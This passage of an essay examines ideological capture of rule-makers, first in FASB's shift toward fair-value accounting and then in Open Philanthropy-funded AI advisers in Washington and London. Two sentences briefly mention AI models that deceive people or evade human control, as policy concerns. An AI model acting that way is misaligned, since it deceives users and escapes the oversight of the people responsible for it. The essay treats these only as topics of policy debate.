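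The board has seven full-time members, who serve five-year terms and may be eligible for a second, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair*. The Financial Accounting Foundation (2026) advertised a single seven-year term for the next chair. Members come from different professional backgrounds. The board that voted on pension accounting in 1985 consisted of three auditors, a company accountant, an investor, an academic and a former government regulator.

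Professional groups representing these constituencies originally chose the foundation's trustees, who chose the board. *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014) describes how reforms in 1987, 2002 and 2008 took that power from the groups, and sitting trustees now choose their own successors. The 2008 reform also cut the board from seven members to five and let the chair set its agenda, which had previously required a majority vote (*Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time*, CFO, 2008). The foundation restored the board to seven members after two years.

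To make a rule, the board publishes an exposure draft, invites comment letters and then votes. A simple majority of four members can change how every public company in the country reports its profits, with no outside ballot like ISO's.

### One bank, two sets of accounts

Under historical cost, a company records an asset at what it paid, with some adjustments. Under fair value, it records what it could sell the asset for in an orderly market. Suppose a bank has bonds that cost 100 and owes 90 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 10 is its equity, the shareholders' part. Interest rates then rise, and the market price of the bonds falls to 93.

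| | Before the fall | After, at historical cost | After, at fair value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Debts | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Equity | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The same bank has lost 70 per cent of its equity under fair value and none of it under historical cost. If it can keep the bonds until they mature, and the borrowers pay in full, it will get all its money back, and the fair-value equity figure of 3 will have caused needless alarm. If the depositors want their money next week, the bank has only 93 to pay them with, and the historical-cost figure of 10 was misleading. Even under historical cost, a bank must write down loans that it no longer expects to collect.

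Anyone can look up the price of a bond that trades every day, but many assets hardly trade, so a company has to estimate their fair value with a model and its own assumptions. This gives an optimistic manager plenty of room to overstate their value. In 1980 FASB named relevance and reliability as the two primary qualities of useful accounting information, and acknowledged that people often disagree seriously about how much of one to give up for the other. Supporters of fair value usually say it makes accounts more relevant to investors' decisions, while critics say it makes them less reliable, meaning less free from error and bias.

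### Thin political markets

Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar then at Harvard Business School, agrees with the critics. In *Political Standards* (2015), he argues that corporate interests have subtly changed the rules to suit themselves, helped, sometimes unwittingly, by arguments from business academics. They could do this because accounting rules emerge from what he calls thin political markets. *Thin Political Markets*, an article from the same year, explains that corporate managers face little opposition in these markets because they have the expertise and the general public is barely aware of the issue.

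Ramanna adds to Stigler's theory of capture by arguing that consumers would struggle to understand what they were losing even if they organised. Rule-makers also need insiders' knowledge and can't easily get it from anyone else. Insiders therefore don't have to ask for favours. They need only make a technical argument that happens to suit their firm, and they may well believe it.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Accounting System Has Been Captured by Special Interests New Book Charges* summarises the book's account of two groups of insiders who want different rules. Large audit firms lobby for rules they can apply by ticking boxes, because these reduce their legal liability. FASB members from investment banking and asset management generally propose fair-value rules, which can let a firm report profits on assets it has not sold.

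Ramanna had earlier studied two standards on mergers and goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. That study linked companies' positions on the drafts to their donations to members of Congress. Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting*, found the evidence interesting but had doubts about the main conclusion. Donations can show that a company wanted something, but it is harder to show that they influenced a board whose members do not stand for election.

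### What Allen and Ramanna measured

A more direct approach is to examine whether standards change when the people setting them change. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, compared 149 exposure drafts that FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 with the backgrounds of all 39 people who served on the board in those years, and of the 41 SEC commissioners. They chose drafts over final standards because a draft appears before the public comment letters arrive, though companies may already have lobbied in private.

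Allen and Ramanna did not want to rate the drafts themselves, so they used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms, of which there were eight in 1973 and four by 2007. A computer program found the word stems "relevan" and "reliab" in each letter. An assistant who did not know the purpose of the study then read the sentences and judged whether the auditor thought the draft would make accounts more relevant, or less reliable. Each letter received a score for each of these opinions:

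score = 1 − (position of the first such mention ÷ number of words in the letter)

A 1,000-word letter in which the auditor first complains about reliability at word 100 scores 0.9, and a letter with no such complaint scores zero. The formula is based on the assumption that auditors put their main concerns first. Most letters scored zero, and the averages were only 0.07 for lower reliability and 0.04 for higher relevance. The draft with the highest score for lower reliability was a 2005 proposal that would have let a company record an acquired business at fair value, regardless of the price paid. When the researchers checked 54 letters by hand, they agreed with the scores for 49. In the other five, the auditors had made the point in different words.

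For each draft, Allen and Ramanna calculated the share of sitting board members who had come directly from auditing and the share who had come from investment banking or investment management. Auditors held about 40 per cent of the seats on average. No members came from financial services until the 1990s, but by 2007 two of the seven had.

When more board members came from financial services, auditors said more often and more prominently that drafts would reduce reliability and increase relevance. A rise of one standard deviation in the financial share, about eight percentage points, was associated with increases in the reliability and relevance scores equal to 74 and 73 per cent of their respective means. One seat on a seven-member board is 14 percentage points, so by the same estimate one extra member from finance would more than double the average reliability score. The relevance result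 was statistically weaker at first, but became stronger when the researchers added political affiliation to the model.

A background in auditing made no detectable difference, although they had expected former auditors to favour reliability. Longer average service on the board or the SEC was associated with less reliable drafts, but this association disappeared in the full model.

The result for party affiliation was also fragile. FASB members do not declare a party, so Allen and Ramanna searched federal records for donations of more than $200. Boards with more Democratic donors produced drafts that auditors considered more reliable and less relevant, and the effects were nearly as large as those for a background in finance. Both effects disappeared once the model included financial backgrounds. Democratic donors were most common in the board's early years, before anyone had joined from finance,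 so the effects of party and background are hard to separate. Boards with more Republican donors also produced less relevant drafts, and the researchers knew of no theory that would explain this.

With so few people in the sample, one forceful member could have produced the whole pattern. Allen and Ramanna therefore repeated the analysis 39 times, leaving out a different member each time, and the main results held. The results also held when they gave the chairs double weight. The financial-services result held when they used only periods of economic growth.

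In another check, two assistants with more than thirty years' combined experience rated the drafts by hand, again without knowing the hypotheses. The finance result held for the 126 drafts that both methods covered. But the assistants measured relevance by counting the uses of fair value in each draft, up to five. The check is therefore good evidence that boards with more financiers proposed more fair value, but it did not test whether fair value made accounts more relevant.

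A bigger problem is that the financiers joined the board late in the period, when much else in finance was also changing. The regressions control for stock-market returns and volatility but not for a general trend over time, so anything that grew from the 1990s onwards could produce a similar result. They also explain only about 12 per cent of the variation in reliability scores and 7 per cent in relevance scores. Allen and Ramanna accept that the growth of the financial sector may be why its veterans were appointed. Their data cannot separate the effect of a member's own beliefs from the effect of the politics behind the appointment.

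Still, their method is useful wherever a body publishes its drafts, names its members and gets regular comments from the same outsiders. It would work best where sympathetic members join and leave several times, because a general trend would then be a less plausible explanation for the pattern.

### How the board came to agree

Chakravarthy has a different explanation, which starts before the financiers arrived. In 1985 FASB finished the main part of its conceptual framework, a set of statements meant to keep later standards consistent. The biggest question was which of two views of accounting to adopt. On the revenue-and-expense view, accountants should match each period's income with the costs of earning it. On the asset-and-liability view, profit is the change in what a company owns minus what it owes, so accountants must first measure assets and liabilities properly, and current values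 seem a natural way to do that.

The asset-and-liability view was not popular. One audit firm cited a study in which respondents preferred the revenue-and-expense view by more than 11 to one. The framework mixed the two, and people at the time thought it leaned only slightly towards assets and liabilities. But by 1998, a FASB publication said the definitions had "left no doubt" about which view the board had endorsed.

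Chakravarthy attributes this to path dependence, in which a small early choice becomes steadily harder to reverse. Once the board had read its framework one way, reopening the question would have undermined everything built on that reading. The foundation's trustees then seem to have appointed people who accepted it.

To test this, Chakravarthy compared 762 votes by FASB members with the positions their constituencies took in comment letters. Members appointed before the framework dissented in 17.1 per cent of their votes, and those appointed afterwards in 7.3 per cent. Meanwhile, opposition among the constituencies that members supposedly represented rose from 21 to 31 per cent, and among company accountants from 24 to 43 per cent.

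The evidence points more towards selection than towards members changing their minds after joining. Three members who joined before the framework and stayed on afterwards dissented in 24 per cent of their later votes, compared with 10 per cent for newer colleagues voting on the same standards. Some members had also signed comment letters before their appointment, and those who joined after the framework had been more favourable to asset-and-liability drafts than signatories who were never appointed. This result depends on 16 letters from five people, nine of them from one person, so it is suggestive at best. The trustees deliberate in private, so outsiders don't know what they looked for in candidates.

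*Ideological diversity in standard setting* (Chakravarthy, 2019) reports that in all but one of the few dissenting votes on fair-value standards between 1996 and 2007, the dissenter explicitly argued for more fair value, and that no dissenter argued for less.

Chakravarthy and Ramanna could both be right if a board already committed to the theory welcomed financiers who shared it. Chakravarthy does not claim to rule out pressure from the financial industry.

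### Fair value on its merits

A board can also converge on a view because the view is correct. Historical cost is a poor measure of some assets and debts. For example, two firms can usually enter an interest-rate swap, a contract to exchange future interest payments, without paying anything upfront. The swap's historical cost is then zero, even if one firm later owes the other millions. As such contracts spread, any competent board would have had to consider current values, regardless of who its members were.

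Investors, who use accounts rather than prepare them, were the only constituency in Chakravarthy's data that approved of FASB's proposals more after the framework than before. Since the board exists largely to inform investors, its distance from company accountants may show that it was doing its job.

Research on banks also supports fair value. ABF Journal's *New Research Supports Proposed Bank Fair Value Approach* (2013) reported a study that found fair value to be a far more accurate indicator of a bank's risk of failure. Thomas Linsmeier, who co-wrote the study, was then a member of FASB, and his co-author Catherine Shakespeare has since joined the board, according to King & Spalding's *Financial Accounting Foundation Appoints New FASB Member* (2025). These ties are no reason to reject the finding, but replication by sceptics of fair value would be stronger evidence than another study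 by its supporters.

Silicon Valley Bank later came close to the textbook example. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds that it carried at cost, against equity of about $16 billion. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and the bank failed. It had disclosed the losses in the notes to its accounts. One failure is not enough to show whether they belonged in the headline figures.

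### The banks and Congress

Much of the banking industry opposed fair value, which complicates any claim that finance captured the board. Investment banks and fund managers tended to support it, but commercial banks hold many loans to maturity and did not want to report every fall in price. In October 2008 William Isaac, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, went on television to blame the SEC. Governing's *Is 'Fair Value' Accounting Actually Fair?* quotes his claim that marking assets to market had destroyed $500 billion of bank capital. The SEC concluded in a study that December that fair value had not played a meaningful part in the year's bank failures.

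At a hearing in March 2009, members of a House subcommittee sided with the banks and pressed FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules within weeks. In April the board gave companies more room to use their own estimates when markets were inactive and let them keep some losses on debt securities out of reported profit.

A year later FASB tried to go much further the other way, proposing fair value for almost all financial instruments. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), the board received 2,800 comments, most of them bitterly opposed, and members of Congress warned that it would cripple the banking system. FASB retreated, and banks still carry most of their loans at cost. This was not a thin political market in Ramanna's sense, because many well-informed opponents objected once the issue threatened banks' capital during a crisis, though they were bankers and not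 the general public.

In 2010 the board also replaced reliability with faithful representation in its list of fundamental qualities. It explained that people had misunderstood the old word, and some members said readers had taken it to mean that a figure could be verified. Ramanna (2021), in *Unreliable accounts*, used archival material to argue that regulators fabricate such conceptual explanations to defuse criticism. Morley, in *The pluralistic foundations of conceptual veiling*, questioned whether this account works as a general causal explanation. The timing gives Ramanna's suspicion some support, because academics were already attacking fair value as unreliable when the board began considering the change in 2005, but a board that sincerely thought its critics had misread the word would also have changed it.

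### Whether a shared theory is an ideology

Allen and Ramanna use "ideology" loosely, to mean any beliefs regulators bring to their work, as distinct from pressure from lobbyists. The asset-and-liability view clearly fits that definition. It affected which arguments members found persuasive and probably who became a member, and it lasted through years of opposition from the companies that had to apply it.

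But every profession has theories like this. Engineers on a safety committee share a theory of mechanics, and nobody would want to balance them with people who reject it. Accounting theory is less secure than mechanics because it partly concerns what accounts ought to do, but researchers can still test parts of it, for example by checking which measure better predicts bank failures. The view also came with no membership, no funders with a programme and no goals beyond accounting. It is better described as a professional theory that had some of the effects of an ideology. The term "cultural capture" would fit better if standard-setters had adopted the theory because they admired financiers, but neither study measured that.

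The case clearly fails the first of the four tests, because nobody has shown that a movement acted on purpose. If there was a plan, evidence of it would most likely be in the trustees' private discussions of whom to appoint. The rules certainly changed in the theory's direction. By Chakravarthy's measure, standards favouring the asset-and-liability view rose from 9 per cent of the total before the framework to 60 per cent afterwards. The third test is undecided, since new financial products, the industry's interests and the board's own consistency would all have pushed the rules the same way.

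Whether the public lost out is also unsettled, partly because there is no agreed measure of a good accounting rule. Sunder (2009), in *Comments on SEC's S7-27-08*, told the SEC that a study had found little agreement among current and former standard setters about the quality of rules. Judged by purpose alone, the case for capture is stronger against the banks that lobbied in 2009 than against the supporters of fair value, because the banks asked for particular changes and got several within weeks.

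## Donor-funded advisers in Washington and London, 2022 to 2025

Critics say Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, organised the capture of AI policy, whereas the shift in accounting rules had no known organiser. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico also described how effective altruists had got the British government to listen to their views before its AI summit that November, and how the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Many later claims that effective altruists have captured AI policy can be traced to these articles.

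Critics cite these donor-funded advisers to support two different charges. The first is that the network serves AI companies by getting lawmakers to worry about distant catastrophes instead of passing rules that would cost the companies money now. That would be ordinary regulatory capture, carried out through a charity. The second is that the network promotes a worldview, regardless of the effect on the companies. Only the second charge is ideological capture, and evidence for one charge can count against the other.

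### The fellows in Congress

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the October article for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees that were writing AI rules.

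Nobody seems to dispute these postings. Lazzaro also called the influence covert, but Horizon lists its fellows on its website. Lazzaro's description of the fellows as part of a Silicon Valley effort to sway officials from the inside is an inference about motive.

Heinrich's office is a good test of whether donor-funded fellows changed policy. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says there was a direct channel of influence because Heinrich took a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy in 2022 and Schumer later chose him to help lead the inquiry. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so his interest in the subject predated the fellow and probably explains Schumer's choice. The most prominent request in the four senators' roadmap, published in May 2024, was for at least $32 billion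 a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation. The roadmap proposed little that would bind the developers of frontier models, so if the fellows were there to win strict rules on extreme risks, they had very little success with these senators.

### How a fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had earlier helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls meeting many people at CSET who understood the technology but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy incubated a fellowship for such people and gave almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

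Horizon chooses the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. Fellows then talk to offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. The fellow and host decide on the work together, and the host supervises it. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. A later recruitment notice at Rutgers lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

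Not all of the work concerns AI. One early fellow helped run a government programme that sent out free Covid tests.

Horizon's income has grown a lot since the initial $2.9 million. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors the filings need not name. The couple therefore gave at least 39 per cent of the total, and possibly much more.

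Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. These safeguards would stop a donor from dictating a clause in a bill, but they would not hinder one who makes no requests and expects that more people with a technical background in government will mean more attention to AI risk.

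### Conflict rules written for companies

Press accounts usually trace these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Cusick (2006), writing on behalf of the federal ethics office, reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that borrowed staff must follow the same ethics standards as other executive-branch employees.

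The House generally forbids private money for official work but makes an exception for educational fellowships that give no undue advantage to special interests. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), members can choose their fellows but should not give them duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. In the Senate, the supervising senator must decide whether a programme mainly serves the fellow's education. Senators' offices must report a fellow's outside pay on arrival, on departure and every quarter, according to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). Fellows must disclose their personal finances only if their salary exceeds a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021. Most Horizon fellows earned less than that, so they would not have had to disclose shares in an AI company.

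Compliance with ethics rules for congressional fellows was poor long before Horizon existed. In *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) compared Senate ethics forms with a list of fellows placed through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Only 30 per cent of 230 placements between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms on file. The House did not collect such forms. One Senate fellow received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society while working on an energy bill that the society had endorsed. POGO also places fellows in Congress, and publishes what it pays them.

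The rules would leave a gap even if everyone complied. The Senate rule, as POGO quotes it, bars fellows from working on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" that pays them. Horizon sells nothing, so it is hard to say which AI bill would benefit it. A fellow could also correctly name Horizon on the form as the source of the money without mentioning Open Philanthropy, because nothing requires a fellowship programme to say who funds it. The balance rules of standards bodies have much the same weakness, since they too cover material interests but not shared beliefs.

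### Export controls and the *Washington Examiner*

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, covered the story in 2025. According to its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article focuses on export controls that keep the best AI chips out of China, a policy many effective altruists support.

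Some of its evidence comes from Horizon itself. A Horizon profile described a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee as having supported export controls. Another fellow researched those controls at the agency that administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government.

The article's most prominent example is weaker. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The *Examiner* asked his office whether the fellow had shaped the bill and got no reply. National security hawks had wanted tighter chip controls for their own reasons, and Banks could easily have written such a bill without Horizon's help. Congress left it out of that year's defence act.

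Tim Stretton of POGO told the *Examiner* that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This confuses the charge of ideological capture with that of industry capture. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, would have lost sales under the Banks bill. But Moskovitz, the donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, which has publicly supported export controls, so his beliefs and his investment were aligned.

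The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents obtained under freedom-of-information law to examine that connection. Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET, held senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 act, and Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round at about the time the two men joined the government. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

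But the same documents show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that was the case here, their money may have helped Buchanan's views reach the White House without changing them.

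### RAND and the Biden order

The most direct evidence about the text of a rule concerns RAND. Matheny became its head after leaving the White House. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, to be spent at his discretion. He used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Until December 2023, Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

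In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, which covers AI safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023. The comparison is useful, but much of the drafting was probably done by the time of that hearing, since Biden signed the order only six weeks later. Cruz is less careful in the rest of the letter. He wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies and presents the order as a plan to censor Americans.

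RAND's replies leave many of the claims about its role unanswered. A spokesman told Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) includes a comment from RAND that it researches important topics and then shares the research. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, yet in October 2023 he had told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed a major executive action due the following week. Both statements can be true if his staff did the drafting. RAND has advised governments on security since the 1940s, so they often ask it for this kind of help. The drafts would show how much the White House took from RAND and how much it had already decided, but neither side has published them.

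The order covered much more than catastrophic risk, as a comparison of its main provisions with the groups that wanted them shows.

| Provision | Priority for EA-linked groups? | Others who wanted it, or earlier sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including safety test results | Yes | Security officials |
| The standards agency NIST writes guidelines for testing models | Yes | Companies, which had promised such tests in July 2023; many civil society groups |
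| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | Biosecurity officials |
| Cloud companies identify foreign customers | Partly | Security officials; a Trump order of January 2021 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Little | Groups worried about fraud and elections |
| Principles for employers using AI on workers | No | Unions |
| Guidance against discrimination in housing, benefits and criminal justice | No | Civil rights groups |
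| Safeguards when federal agencies use AI | No | Civil rights and privacy groups |

Section 4 closely matched EA priorities. It included a model's ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers that could bring the model under the reporting rule. But the sections on workers, civil rights and privacy followed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published a year earlier, which dealt mainly with present harms.

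The critics still have a point that the order's provisions differed in strength. The reporting requirement was the order's main direct obligation on AI developers, and it rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents place demands on private firms. Much of what civil rights groups obtained was guidance or instructions to agencies. The exception was a set of safeguards for the government's own AI, which required agencies to stop using systems that did not comply. No publicly known model had then reached the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a company that crossed it had to report but did not need permission to continue. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

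### Britain before the summit

In March 2023 the British government dismissed existential risk from AI as "high impact, low probability" in a white paper. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety and chosen Ian Hogarth to chair a taskforce with £100 million. Hogarth, an investor, had just written a widely read article on the dangers of "God-like AI".

Politico found EA connections throughout this effort. Three of the four partner organisations that the taskforce named in September had received money from EA-linked donors. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two researchers, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and described himself as "EA-adjacent". Luke Kemp, a researcher at a Cambridge centre on existential risk, said there had "definitely been a push" to move people from such centres into government. He had objected to the push because people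 in the field had connections with the companies they wanted to regulate.

The British government also sought people concerned about AI safety. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was preparing the AI Safety Summit for Rishi Sunak, told an effective altruism (EA) conference in London that they should consider joining the civil service or going there on secondment. The government denied that Clifford was a core member of the movement and disputed that EA had shaped its policy.

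OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and six days later all three signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak had also hoped to make Britain a centre of AI regulation, so he had reason to take up the subject without a fellow's prompting. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had been lobbying ministers for years and that he doubted they had become any better at it. However, the effective altruism movement had organised the extinction statement through the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, and it had people ready to send when the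 government wanted them.

The Bletchley Declaration, a nonbinding statement that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit on 1 November 2023, includes both the movement's priorities and those of others. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singles out biotechnology and cybersecurity. It also lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy as matters to address, and it does not mention extinction. The signatories included China and many governments with no known EA advisers.

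The taskforce became a lasting institution, the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models but has no legal power to stop a release. In February 2025 the government, by then Labour, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By the end of 2025 Britain had passed no law on frontier models.

### A dozen fellows and 3,400 lobbyists

Industry lobbyists far outnumbered the advisers. Wei and colleagues cite figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023. Public Citizen counted about 3,400 in all, of whom 85 per cent, or roughly 2,900, represented industry. Lazzaro reports that five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

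These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference. The $69 million covers every issue the companies lobbied on, from tax to privacy, and a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a filing counts as working on it. A fellow works on AI every day and has access to drafts that lobbyists never see. Wei was also a fellow at RAND when the study appeared. This does not affect the lobbying figures, but it is relevant because the interviews covered influence by companies and not by donors.

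Technology companies and investors have also funded government advisers. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reported that staff in the White House science office had been paid indirectly by Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and large investor in AI companies.

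Opponents of strict rules soon organised as well, and any capture of Congress by the fellows was brief. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign in 2024 led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu said that frontier models "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to prevent.

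Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. He said rules for frontier models would apply to the richest companies and not to start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that any limit on who may build "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. Both effects are possible. A licence requirement could keep rivals out, but the Biden order created only a reporting duty, which costs a large company little. The order is therefore weak evidence that the companies were using the movement to shut out competitors.

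### The distraction claim

Critics more often complain that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and benefits. This is the main reason they give for thinking the public lost out.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

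This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a minister only so many summits, while someone answering a survey can be very worried about everything. The participants also saw a few headlines once, whereas an official might hear the same message from colleagues for two years.

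The Biden order dealt with both kinds of harm at length, but the critics have a better case in Britain, because the government deliberately focused the summit on misuse and loss of control of frontier models. Although one round table covered elections, bias and inequality, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity that had sidelined the people most affected by AI. It is doubtful that those people would otherwise have got their own summit, since the March white paper had offered them little.

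The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The *Examiner* accused its fellows of amplifying the donors' fears. One subject it listed, AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is a central worry of the donors, but most of the others were present harms, such as chatbots that could encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the electricity that data centres use. These are the harms that EA money is said to distract people from. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what the fellows write.

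Müller and Spielkamp make a philosophical argument for the distraction claim. Longtermists multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake. If a trillion people might live in the future, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, which outweighs almost any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are guesses, since there is no record of how often civilisations survive building advanced AI. They also object that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity, so the method looks neutral while favouring one kind of ethics. They add that a longer chain of events, in which violations of rights weaken democracy until it cannot handle a crisis, could be just as dangerous but is harder to model and gets less attention.

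The objection to false precision is strong, but it applies mainly to people who reason in this way. Even without counting future generations, a one per cent chance of killing everyone alive today means about 80 million expected deaths. That figure is only as reliable as the one per cent estimate, but governments prepare for nuclear accidents and pandemics using guesses that are not much better. Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that companies like to discuss extinction because it does not threaten their business. The industry later fought SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks, which suggests that companies did feel threatened once someone proposed a law.

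### A closed community of experts

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make what is probably the critics' best argument, because it does not require anybody to give orders. They studied four places where the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, people motivated by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read a forum, get career advice from a related group, win a prize for an essay on AI risk and then take a job in a think tank, with the same few donors paying at most stages. By the time the student advises a senator, their moral commitments and technical opinions are hard to separate.

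This resembles the accounting board, whose members came to agree largely because the trustees appointed people who already agreed. It also explains how influence could persist despite all of Horizon's safeguards. An official who hears the same answer from five experts may think each checked it independently, when all five learned it from the same forecasts.

The argument that this community is insular does not establish whether its beliefs are correct. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, were prominent long before the community existed and came to share its main worry. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field forms its beliefs but do not measure what governments did with them. The *Examiner* also reports that some Horizon fellows have published essays against apocalyptic predictions and heavy regulation, so the path from the forum to the Senate is evidently open to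 some dissenters.

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, grew out of a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They also argue that these ideologies inherited assumptions from twentieth-century eugenics. This account is seriously limited as evidence of capture, because the family includes both people who want to race towards AGI and people who want to slow it down, so knowing that someone belongs to it doesn't help predict which rules they will ask for. Their practical argument is more useful to people who write standards. Engineers normally test a product against a specification of what it is for, and a system meant to do everything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres would rather have developers build systems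 with a defined purpose. An adviser who takes AGI for granted might never suggest that option to a committee.

### What the money bought

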